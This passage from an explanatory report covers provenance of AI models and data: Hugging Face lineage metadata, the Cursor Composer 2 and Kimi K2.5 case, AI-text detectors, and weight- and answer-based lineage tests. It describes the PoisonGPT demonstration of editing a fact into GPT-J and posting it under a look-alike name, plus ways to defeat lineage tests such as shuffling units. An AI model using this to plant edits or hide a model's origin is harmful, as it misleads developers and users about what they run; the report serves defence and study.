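These fields are easy to fill in, and visitors can use them to find a model's descendants. But `base_model` holds only a repository name, not a hash, and the entry for a merge omits each parent's share. Distillation, pruning and fact editing have no relation type, so a publisher has to describe them in the text of the model card. Naming the parent is also optional in Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*.

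A March 2025 copy of the Hub's metadata, which accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), has 11 different values in the relation field. A program that handles only the four documented types would therefore fail on some entries.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a software product. In CycloneDX 1.7, each part can have a `pedigree` that lists its ancestors, descendants, variants, commits and patches, with free-text notes. An ancestor's entry can include its version, licence and hashes, so Ben could identify the exact base file. The fields suit copied and modified software better than weights. For example, a patch can be labelled a "backport", but there is no category for quantization or distillation, so Ben would have to describe them in the notes.

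SPDX 3.0 stores each relationship as a separate statement with a type from a fixed list. Ben could write that his chat model is `descendantOf` the base and `trainedOn` the example set. One statement can name several parents, which suits merges, but the list has no specific type for merging, quantization or distillation.

SPDX also lets the writer mark a relationship as complete or incomplete, or make no claim either way. Ben can therefore state that his model has no other parent. When a Hugging Face card lists one parent, readers can't tell whether it was the only one or the publisher forgot to list the others.

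### How complete the records are

In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (August 2026), Lu, Qian and Jin examined the metadata of 191,375 public Hugging Face repositories from a May snapshot. They searched for small and derived models by size, format, type of tuning, subject and family name. Of the repositories they found, 53.5% named an upstream model and 46.8% had a licence tag.

The other 46.5% include models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. The search favoured derived models, so the figures do not describe the whole Hub. An undated count by librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* covered far more of the Hub and found a named base for 336,632 of 886,925 models (38%).

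The type of relation appeared in the same 53.5% of repositories as the parent's name, which suggests that the Hub usually infers the type instead of publishers entering it. Many of these entries may therefore be a program's guesses about how a model was made from its parent.

Lu and colleagues also assigned each repository a role, such as adapter or merge, from its public metadata. One expert checked 60 repositories for each of five roles. The evidence supported the assigned role for every fine-tuned model, adapter and quantized model, but for only 72% of base models and 55% of merged or mixed ones. A single repository can show signs of being a base model, a merge and a converted file at once. The expert could see only public records, so the check could not reveal a parent model that a publisher had left out.

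Research papers were no better at identifying parents. In a check of 200 papers about small or derived models, only 28% gave strict evidence for one main upstream family, although 79% gave enough to sort the model into a broad group. When a paper mentions Llama, it may be the parent, the teacher, a model that graded the answers or just a model used for comparison.

Lu and colleagues propose a record with seven fields:

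- the model's role
- the form of its files
- its relation to a paper
- its relation to upstream models
- the strength of the evidence for that relation
- the other material released with it
- its licence or access terms.

The strength-of-evidence field is the most useful addition to the formats above. It would let a reader tell whether the publisher named the parent model or somebody guessed it from the model's name.

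Even when a model's parent is recorded, other information changes from one generation to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They built family trees by linking fine-tuned models to their parents, then compared the metadata and model cards of related models. Licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, often in violation of the parent's licence. Copyleft licences require derived works to keep the same terms. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Models with the same parent also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

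A developer who reads only the newest model's card may see a permissive licence that its publisher had no right to grant. To find the terms that apply, they have to trace the model back through every parent, which they may be unable to do if even one parent is unrecorded.

### The case of Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software, in March 2026. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the improvement to reinforcement learning and "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training on bulk text. It did not name the model Cursor had started from.

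A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed the Cursor app's traffic through a program on their own computer and read the name of the model in a request:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The previous Composer model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The internal file name was in effect an accidental provenance record. It was accurate but incomplete, because it did not indicate the continued pretraining. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

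Cursor confirmed the link the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. An executive said that about a quarter of the total computing had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That split is a fair measure of effort, but it doesn't show how much of Composer's behaviour came from Kimi. Under Cisco's definition, training that starts from another model's weights always creates a link, whatever the share of computing.

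By 20 March, Moonshot had congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's technical report, also from March, named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and described each stage of training. A 6 April copy of the launch post linked to the report but still didn't mention Kimi.

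VentureBeat suggested that Cursor's omission may also have breached the attribution terms for K2.5. Moonshot AI's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently, even if they use only a derived model. The partnership may have had different terms, so the missing name doesn't prove a breach.

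For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor named the Kimi checkpoint on its own product page. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed, so outsiders know the parent model but not all the data used to modify it.

The case also drew political attention in April, when two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), noted public allegations that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale. If the allegations are true, Composer 2 also descends from those American models under Cisco's definition, but Cursor could not have learned this from Kimi's weights alone.

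The committees' November report warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report's recommendations include a bill of materials for AI and a standard for model provenance. A bill of materials for Composer 2 with one accurate ancestor entry would have disclosed the link on the first day.

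*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor may drop Chinese models. Cursor had already announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model would have no link to Kimi under Cisco's definition, unless Cursor trains it on Composer's answers.

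## Estimating origin when there is no record

Fynn identified Composer 2's parent because a file name happened to appear in a network request. Without a record or a leak like this, people have to estimate origin from the text or model itself. For text, they look for wording that models use often and people rarely use. For models, they measure how closely two models' answers or weights match.

### Measuring how much a model has edited a text

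Many detectors classify a text as either human or AI, so they have no label for Ben's 100 AI-edited examples. Some mixed texts have clear boundaries, for instance when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. But if a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's wording, so there is no boundary to find. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this second case by estimating the amount of AI editing in the whole text.

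The researchers first needed texts with a known amount of editing. They collected reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages that people had written before large language models were widely available, and had three commercial models edit them using 303 prompts, from correcting grammar to adding vivid detail. The same models also wrote an entirely new counterpart to each human text. This gave 60,000 texts for training and 6,000 for testing, at a cost of about $530.

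The next step was to measure how far each edited text had moved from its original. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and the cosine distance d between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. EditLens learns to predict

score = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. A distance of 0.09 gives a score of 0.5. A corrected typo usually stays below the lower limit, so the text still counts as fully human. Beyond the upper limit, the edited text counts as fully AI-generated.

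Three people with long exposure to AI writing checked this distance measure by comparing 100 pairs of edited texts and choosing the text with more AI editing in each pair. Their agreement with the measure was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect, so the distance is a reasonable target but far from exact.

Finally, a language model with 24 billion weights learned to predict the score from the edited text alone. Two cut-offs turn the score into three classes. These were the results on the test texts, in percent:

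| Detector | Accuracy | F1, human | F1, AI-edited | F1, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| GPTZero | 74.7 | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| Pangram | 73.0 | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of a detector's labels that are right, and R is recall, the share of the texts in a class that it finds. All three detectors do well on fully generated text, and EditLens's advantage is mostly on edited text. The comparison favours EditLens somewhat, because the test texts came from the same procedure as its training texts. Its average F1 fell from 90.4 to 85.0 on text from a model absent from its training data, and to 86.6 on emails, which were also absent.

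The classes also depend on the chosen cut-offs. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used a smaller public version of EditLens and set the cut-off between human and AI-edited text at 0.16. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center used the same version with a cut-off of 0.2. A page that scores 0.18 is therefore classed as AI-edited in the first study and human in the second.

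### Errors on lightly edited text

Shan and colleagues ran the smaller EditLens on 273,420 edited texts. Three models had made them from about 1,000 human documents, using 31 of EditLens's own test prompts. The table shows how the detector classified texts with different amounts of change, measured by the share of words that differed from the original:

| Words changed | Texts | Classed as human | Classed as AI-edited | Classed as AI-generated |
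|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 14.4% | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 4.8% | 77.7% | 17.5% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 1.4% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 3.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |

EditLens classified more than half of the lightly edited texts as human. Some of these aren't errors, since it is designed to count texts with the smallest edits as human. But a rule that allows a fifth of the words to change is much looser than one that allows only typo fixes, and a developer who needs to know whether a model has edited a text at all can't rely on this detector. It also classified nearly half of the most heavily edited texts as AI-generated, even though each began as a person's draft.

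A much simpler method had the opposite weakness. Shan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 14 statistics of style, such as the variety of the vocabulary and the length of the sentences. They compared the two methods by AUC, the chance that a random text from one class gets a higher score than a random text from the other:

| Method | Human or AI-edited? | AI-edited or AI-generated? |
|---|---|---|
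| EditLens (smaller version) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Statistics of style | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.94 | 0.99 |

This is probably because editing has different effects from generation, not just weaker ones. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts and spread their words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and the spread of words slightly less even. By these statistics, an edited text stays close to its human original, but EditLens can also detect words that are more common in edited texts, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in them as in the human texts.

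A single score also hides where the editing is. A model that changes every sentence slightly and a model that rewrites one paragraph completely can produce the same total. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, therefore estimate two things for each word: whether a model edited it, and how large the edit was. For a whole text, they multiply the share of edited words Q by the average size of the edits M:

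S = QM.

S is 0.16 when Q = 0.8 and M = 0.2, and it stays the same if the two values are swapped. We therefore need the separate values to tell which kind of editing took place.

Given one edited and one unedited word chosen at random, MixDetect scores the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. It is less good at estimating the size of an edit, and its estimates for substituted words have a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values. It can therefore help a reader find passages worth checking, but its label on any particular word is weak evidence.

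### A benchmark that turns human text into AI text

A natural assumption is that detection gets easier as a model rewrites more of a text. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, tested this on 15,722 human documents: student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. Models rewrote each document in eight steps. Each step started from the previous version, covered more sentences and used a set type of edit:

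| Step | Sentences rewritten so far | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 1 | 15% | polish |
| 2 | 25% | paraphrase |
| 3 | 40% | change of style |
| 4 | 50% | compress |
| 5 | 60% | expand |
| 6 | 75% | change of style |
| 7 | 90% | paraphrase |
| 8 | 100% | polish |

The researchers chose which sentences a model would rewrite, so they know which spans of text it rewrote. The labels are less exact for single words. If a model rewrites a ten-word sentence and keeps nine of the words, all ten are still labeled as AI-written.

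Some detectors failed even on the complete document. Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to the wording, flagged 48% of untouched news articles and 49% of those with 15% of their sentences rewritten, but only 24% of those a model had rewritten completely. RADAR had almost no false alarms on news, but it caught only 2% of the fully rewritten articles.

Detectors that classify single sentences had trouble midway through the steps. Claude Haiku, a small general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a detector, had an F1 of 65.5% on essays at step 3, 52.7% at step 4, and 69.7% at step 5. The drop at step 4 is striking because a detector's F1 tends to rise with the AI share, since fewer of its flags are false when there are more AI sentences. DAMASHA, a detector that classifies single words, marked only 7.6% of the words in the final news articles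 as AI, although all of them were AI by then.

At step 4, half of the sentences are AI-written, but the text is also compressed, and either could make detection harder. To separate the two explanations, Bsharat and colleagues varied the share of rewritten sentences while keeping the type of edit fixed, and then did the reverse. Compressed text was generally harder to detect than paraphrased or expanded text with the same share of rewritten sentences, so the even mix of human and AI sentences can't be the whole explanation. A model that shortens a sentence mostly removes words and adds few of its own, which probably gives a detector less evidence.

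EditLens wasn't among the detectors in this benchmark, and compression may be less of a problem for it. In Shan and colleagues' data, its smaller version classed as human only 3.9% of texts that a model had made more concise, compared with 41.7% of texts after grammar correction. However, those prompts let a model rework the whole text, while the benchmark let it rework only one sentence at a time. Detectors became steadier after training on the benchmark, so a developer who knows roughly how a collection was made can improve a detector by training it on examples made in the same way.

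### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags if AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows what happens in two collections of 10,000 texts:

| AI share of the collection | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
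| 1% | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49% |

Both rows use the same detector, but the second collection has 99 human texts for every AI text, so wrongly flagging 1% of the human texts produces about as many flags as the AI texts do. For 99% of the flags in that collection to be right, the detector would have to flag at most about one human text in 10,000 while still catching 95% of the AI texts.

In a Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on 490,000 English-language web pages from crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It flagged about 1% of the pages from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of those flags must have been false alarms. On .com pages, the share flagged rose from about 1.07% in 2021 and 2022 to 9.35% in 2026. If the false-alarm rate has stayed the same, roughly one .com flag in ten is wrong. On .edu pages, the share rose only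 from about 0.5% to 1.03%, so about half of the flags there, or some eight pages out of 16, could be false, and nobody can tell which ones from the scores.

The share of AI text in the whole collection is much easier to estimate. If a detector flags a share f of the texts, catches a share c of AI texts and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, the AI share is

(f − e) / (c − e).

In the first collection above, the detector flags 10.4% of the texts, and (10.4 − 1)/(95 − 1) gives 10%. In the second, it flags 1.94%, and the formula gives 1%. Both estimates are correct, even though half of the flags in the second collection are wrong. The formula requires accurate values for c and e, which vary with language, subject and type of editing. Pew's figure, that 10% of pages in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing, is the uncorrected share of pages flagged. This is one reason it differs from Visokay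 and colleagues' estimate of 24%, which corrects for both missed texts and false alarms.

A second detector helps less than one might expect. Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. But humans wrote most of the pages, so two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same company developed both detectors, so they may also share some mistakes.

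Ben's collection is an easy case because 40% of it involves AI. In Shan and colleagues' test, the smaller EditLens, set to flag 1% of human texts, caught 98.7% of AI-generated texts and 76.0% of AI-edited ones. At those rates, Ben would get about 378 flags, of which 372 would be right. He would miss four of his 300 AI-generated examples and 24 of his 100 AI-edited ones. He would miss many more if the AI-edited examples were typically human drafts that a model had lightly corrected.

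### Testing a model through its answers

The equivalent question for a model is whether somebody made it from a particular parent. If the model is available only as an online service, a tester can send it prompts and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The test relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so the fine-tuned model still gives many of the same answers as its parent.

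The difficulty is deciding how much agreement is suspicious, since unrelated models agree quite often too. The test therefore measures the suspect against a set of control models, which the tester chooses because they resemble the possible parent but can't be ancestors of the suspect. It works like this:

1. The tester draws T short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
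2. The suspect, the possible parent and every control model each supply one next token per prompt.
3. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent give the same token, and the matching share μᵢ for each control.
4. For each control, a statistical test gives the probability of a gap as large as μ − μᵢ by chance.
5. The tester declares a link only if the possible parent beats every control by a significant margin.

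Suppose Ben's chat model agrees with its base on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. With p as the average of the two shares, the gap in standard errors is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T) = 0.14 / 0.022 ≈ 6.3,

which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. If the base had matched on only 500 prompts, z would be 0.9 and the test would find no link. With 10,000 prompts, the same gap of two percentage points would give a z of 2.8.

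Each comparison adds another chance of a fluke, so the thresholds get stricter as the number of controls grows. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. The controls were all the popular pretrained models in each benchmark, so the method doesn't seem to need carefully selected controls. However, the largest models had 4 billion weights, so the test's accuracy on a system the size of Composer 2 is unknown. The precision also depends on what share of the suspected models are really derived, for the same reason as with text.

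The 5% limit covers only chance errors from the choice of prompts. The test also assumes that high agreement means descent, but two medical models that different teams trained on similar textbooks may agree far more with each other than with any general-purpose control. If a control secretly descends from the same parent, it raises the threshold for detecting descent and can hide a real link. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect's owner isn't trying to defeat the test, for instance by adding noise to the answers.

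A later method, *Stemma* (2026), relaxes that last assumption slightly. The tester uses the source model's scores for possible next tokens to build a fingerprint, then needs only ordinary text from the suspect model. The suspect model's owner may know how the method works in general, but not which probes the tester will send. *Stemma* also counts two services as related if they run the same model under different configurations, which suits cases where a company runs someone else's model with its own instructions.

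### Testing a model through its weights

If both models' weights are available, much stronger evidence is possible. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate exact p-values, using the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order.

A typical layer contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so every order of the units is equally likely. Standard training methods treat all units alike, so they don't introduce an order either. So if two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other. But if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 17 is still recognisably the same unit in both.

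The simplest version of the test measures the similarity of the two models, then shuffles the units of one of them 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to give the highest similarity. The p-value is therefore 0.01 when the original order gives the highest. This holds whatever data the two developers used.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles. The faster version pairs each unit in the first model with its most similar partner in the second, one to one, and checks whether the partners are in the same positions. With ten units, the probability that all ten match by chance is 1 in 3,628,800. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the p-values for related models were too small for a computer to represent in the usual number format.

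Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens starting from its parent's weights. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same recipe but different random starting weights, and the tests correctly found no link.

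Their results also show that a model's answers alone can be misleading evidence of its origin. Llama 2's next-token predictions were closer to those of the original Llama, which doesn't share its starting weights, than to those of CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2.

Shuffling the units of a copied model defeats the exact test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for such cases. Many models use two weight matrices side by side in each layer, and a shuffle has to rearrange both in the same way or the model stops working. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the pairings match. It does not guarantee exact p-values, but on the 141 independent pairs its results were spread out as p-values should be, and on related pairs they were close to zero. The test also works on parts of models, and Zhu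 and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

The weight test counts a student model as independent if it starts from new random weights, even if it learned everything from its teacher's answers, so it misses most distillation between companies. It is better suited to the question of hidden traits, because Cloud and colleagues' theorem requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. Ben could use it to check whether a teacher and a student are a risky pair.

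#### Cisco's toolkit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, the software behind the definition of a link in the previous section, packages several weight comparisons for everyday use. It first compares the two models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If these don't settle the matter, it compares five features of the weights:

- the geometric relations between the vectors for different tokens
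- the lengths of those vectors, which reflect how common each token was in training
- the small normalization layers, which change little in fine-tuning
- the way the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers.

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and counts 0.70 or more as a link. It can also search about 150 base models for a model's closest relatives, but it can't find a parent outside that collection.

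Cisco says that identical configurations are enough to confidently class two models as related. That is hard to reconcile with its own rule that a shared design doesn't count as a link, or with Zhu and colleagues' two models from the same recipe, which had identical designs but no common weights. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated independent copies of popular designs, so such cases presumably go on to the second stage.

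The three methods have different samples and requirements, so their figures aren't a ranking:

| Test | What the tester needs | Sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | answers from the suspect, the possible parent and the controls | over 600 models | 90–95% | 80–90% |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | both sets of weights, same architecture | 210 pairs, 69 related | depends on the chosen p-value | 100% |
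| Cisco | both sets of weights | 111 pairs, 55 related | 100% | 93% |

Cisco describes four errors by its kit, all of them missed links to real descendants that had undergone drastic distillation or a complete change of vocabulary. The kit therefore found 51 of 55 links and raised no false alarms. Cisco's two percentages follow from these counts.

### Finding what changed

A lineage test shows that two models are related, but not what changes were made between them. If a developer edits one stored fact, the new model still gives the same answers as its parent on almost every random prompt, so a test that compares answers easily identifies the parent but rarely detects the edit.

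Once the tester has the parent's weights, a direct edit is simple to find. Subtracting the parent from the suspect gives zero everywhere except in the edited matrix, which locates the layer. With the editing formula from the previous section, the difference there is

W′ − W = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Every row of this difference is a multiple of the same vector k, so the difference has rank 1. For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) has rank 1 because both rows are multiples of (1, 2). The rank is a clue to the operation, since a merged rank-8 adapter leaves differences of rank 8 or less, while training all the weights normally leaves differences of much higher rank. The tester can reverse the edit by subtracting the difference or going back to the parent's file. They can find out which fact changed by running the names of people and companies through the parent and looking for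 the one whose vector points along k.

Without the parent model, a tester can't determine from the weights whether a matrix was edited. The suspect's matrix W′ equals (W′ − D) + D for any rank-1 matrix D, so in principle it could be the result of any rank-1 edit to some earlier matrix. A tester can still look for oddities, such as one direction with an unusually strong effect, but ordinary training could also produce them. Later changes make even a comparison with the parent harder. Quantization alters nearly every weight, and further fine-tuning adds thousands of small changes that are hard to separate from the edit.

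Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave a readable trace in a model's activations. To look for one, a tester runs the parent model and the suspect on the same texts, unrelated to that subject, and computes the average of h′(x) − h(x), where h(x) and h′(x) are the parent's and the suspect's activations on text x. Adding a multiple of this average to the parent's activations exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught, so the tester can look for hints of the subject in the parent's answers.

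The experiments on hidden preferences by Blank and colleagues and by Amjith and colleagues suggest that this can work when a model has learned one simple preference, such as a love of cats. Ben's 1,000 examples cover many subjects, so the average would probably show little more than that his model had learned to answer questions. Even a clear trace of cats would only show what the model learned, not whether a person or another model wrote the examples.

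### Order, intent and authorship

A text detector uses only the final text, so it must give identical texts the same score even if their histories differ. For example, the score for "The meeting is now on Tuesday" is the same whether a person wrote it and a model approved it or the model wrote it and the person approved it.

Even when the order in which a person and an AI worked on a text affects its wording, a middling detector score is ambiguous. In Thai and colleagues' experiments, one round of AI editing raised the score of human text by 0.38 on average, and expert human editing lowered that of AI text by 0.33. A score of 0.5 could therefore belong to an AI-edited human draft or to human-edited AI output. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues propose a four-class detector that treats a text's creator and editor separately. It can work only to the extent that traces of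 the first draft's style survive the editing.

Deletions are a bigger problem because MixDetect labels only the words that remain in the final text. If a model removes the sentence "These results are preliminary" from a person's report and changes nothing else, every remaining word is human-written, but the meaning has changed.

The tests on models also can't show which of two models is the parent, because the measured agreement is the same in both directions. The tester has to rely on release dates or other outside evidence. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base also count as related in Zhu and colleagues' tests, although neither came from the other.

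Neither kind of test can show who made a change or why. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under what Moonshot called an authorised partnership, but the weights would have been identical if Cursor had taken the same file without permission and trained it in the same way.

A test also can't give certainty about a single item. Suppose that 99% of the texts in Ben's collection that score as high as example 734 are AI-made. The other 1% are human-written, and Ben can't find out whether 734 is among them by running the same detector again.

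## How labels are lost or falsified and what protects them

If Ben's script had stored a record when a model wrote example 734, he wouldn't need a detector to estimate its origin. But stored labels can also fail. Someone can drop a label while converting or reposting a file, write a false one at the start, or change the component without updating its description. A missing step can also hide the real source, even when every statement in the record is true.

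### Four documented failures

Washington Post reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora and confirmed that it had a C2PA manifest naming OpenAI (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They posted it to eight large platforms, all of which removed the manifest. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, and they had to open the description to find out. In an audit by the news outlet Indicator, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. Training data can lose its labels just as easily, even by accident. If a colleague exports only the question and answer columns of Ben's file, all 1,000 examples become unlabelled.

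Nikon's Z6 III camera produced labels that were false from the start. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a user found a way to make the camera sign images fraudulently. One signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Checking the signature or looking for later changes to the file would not have exposed the fraud, because the signature was genuine and nobody had altered the file since it was signed.

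In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited one stored fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Mithril then published the edited model on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page had a warning that it wasn't from the real EleutherAI but didn't mention the false fact. The model had over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, and Mithril's chief executive thought most of those users knew what they were getting.

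Huynh and Hardouin report in *PoisonGPT* that the edited model scored within 0.1% of the original on a standard benchmark. The benchmark tested for toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch a mistake about the Moon. Still, no benchmark can cover every fact someone might change. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was advertising a tool for certifying where models come from.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which a repository imitated an OpenAI model and installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository copied the OpenAI model's card almost word for word, so the card presumably described the original model accurately but not the repository's actual contents. Hugging Face had recorded more than 200,000 downloads by the time it removed the repository.

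The fourth failure, a hidden step, occurred the same month in ordinary software. Attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of programming libraries, each with a validly signed provenance record. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind a security standard for software builds, explains that the records correctly named the repository, the build service and the workflow. The records didn't show that the build had also loaded the attackers' code from a shared cache.

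A step in the history of training data can go unrecorded even without an attacker. Suppose a model writes an answer and someone posts it on a forum without saying that a model wrote it. A dataset builder truthfully records the forum's address, and Ben truthfully records the name of the dataset. Every entry in his lineage graph is correct, but the graph doesn't include the model that wrote the answer.

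### Hashes, signatures and logs

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. Comparing PoisonGPT's hash with one from EleutherAI would have exposed the edit, but a hash from the impostor's page would have matched. Harmless changes also alter a hash, so if Ben saves his examples in a new format, he needs a new record that links the new file to the old one.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, applies hashes and signed manifests to the whole training process. In their system, VAMP, a dataset's creator signs a manifest with hashes of the data and its labels. A developer checks the data and the training software against their manifests before training, then signs a manifest for the finished model. VAMP can hash a large dataset file in chunks, so the developer can check each part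 separately.

Ben's file would pass a hash check even if he had signed 300 wrong labels, so Stokes and colleagues go too far when they write that "the system's integrity is assured" if all the hashes match.

A signature shows who made a statement, as long as the signer has kept the key secret. A certificate links a key to its owner, which lets a computer confirm, for example, that an app came from OpenAI. OpenAI had to withdraw signing certificates twice in 2026 because it could no longer be sure that the keys were secret. On 31 March, a process that signed OpenAI's Mac apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library. OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but that if they had, they could have passed off their own software as OpenAI's.

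The TanStack attackers then reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, code repositories containing signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign of misuse either. OpenAI again replaced the certificates but gave Mac users until 12 June to update, because full revocation would also block new installations of its genuine older apps.

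Revoking a training-data supplier's stolen key would similarly cast doubt on every example the company had ever signed, unless reliable timestamps showed which signatures came before the theft. Revocation also works only if readers check for it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that online tools kept accepting images from cameras with revoked certificates because the standard procedure didn't include that check. Some cameras also kept signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

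A public append-only log prevents people from quietly replacing a statement. Each entry combines a new record rₙ with the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Suppose Ben logs example 734 as "AI-generated" in March and wants to change the label to "human-made" in June. If he rewrites the March entry, its hash and every later hash change, and anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. If he adds a correction instead, both labels remain visible. VAMP stores the hash of each manifest in this kind of log and issues a receipt that lets a reader confirm the entry without searching the log.

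The log doesn't show which of Ben's two labels is true. It also can't reveal a dataset that he never logged.

### Why the EU and Microsoft combine metadata with watermarks

These protections do little for someone who receives a file without its record, as anyone who downloaded the Post's video did. The EU's voluntary code on marking AI content therefore asks AI providers to mark most of their output with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the code's drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for content that may spread online.

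The two marks have different weaknesses. Metadata can hold a detailed, signed history, but a routine upload can remove it. A watermark survives many conversions, but it holds little information, and heavy editing can destroy it. Suppose that 40% of files keep their metadata after a month online and 70% keep their watermark. If the losses were independent, the share of files with at least one mark would be

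1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 82%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because some actions remove both marks, such as when someone rewrites a document in their own words in a new file.

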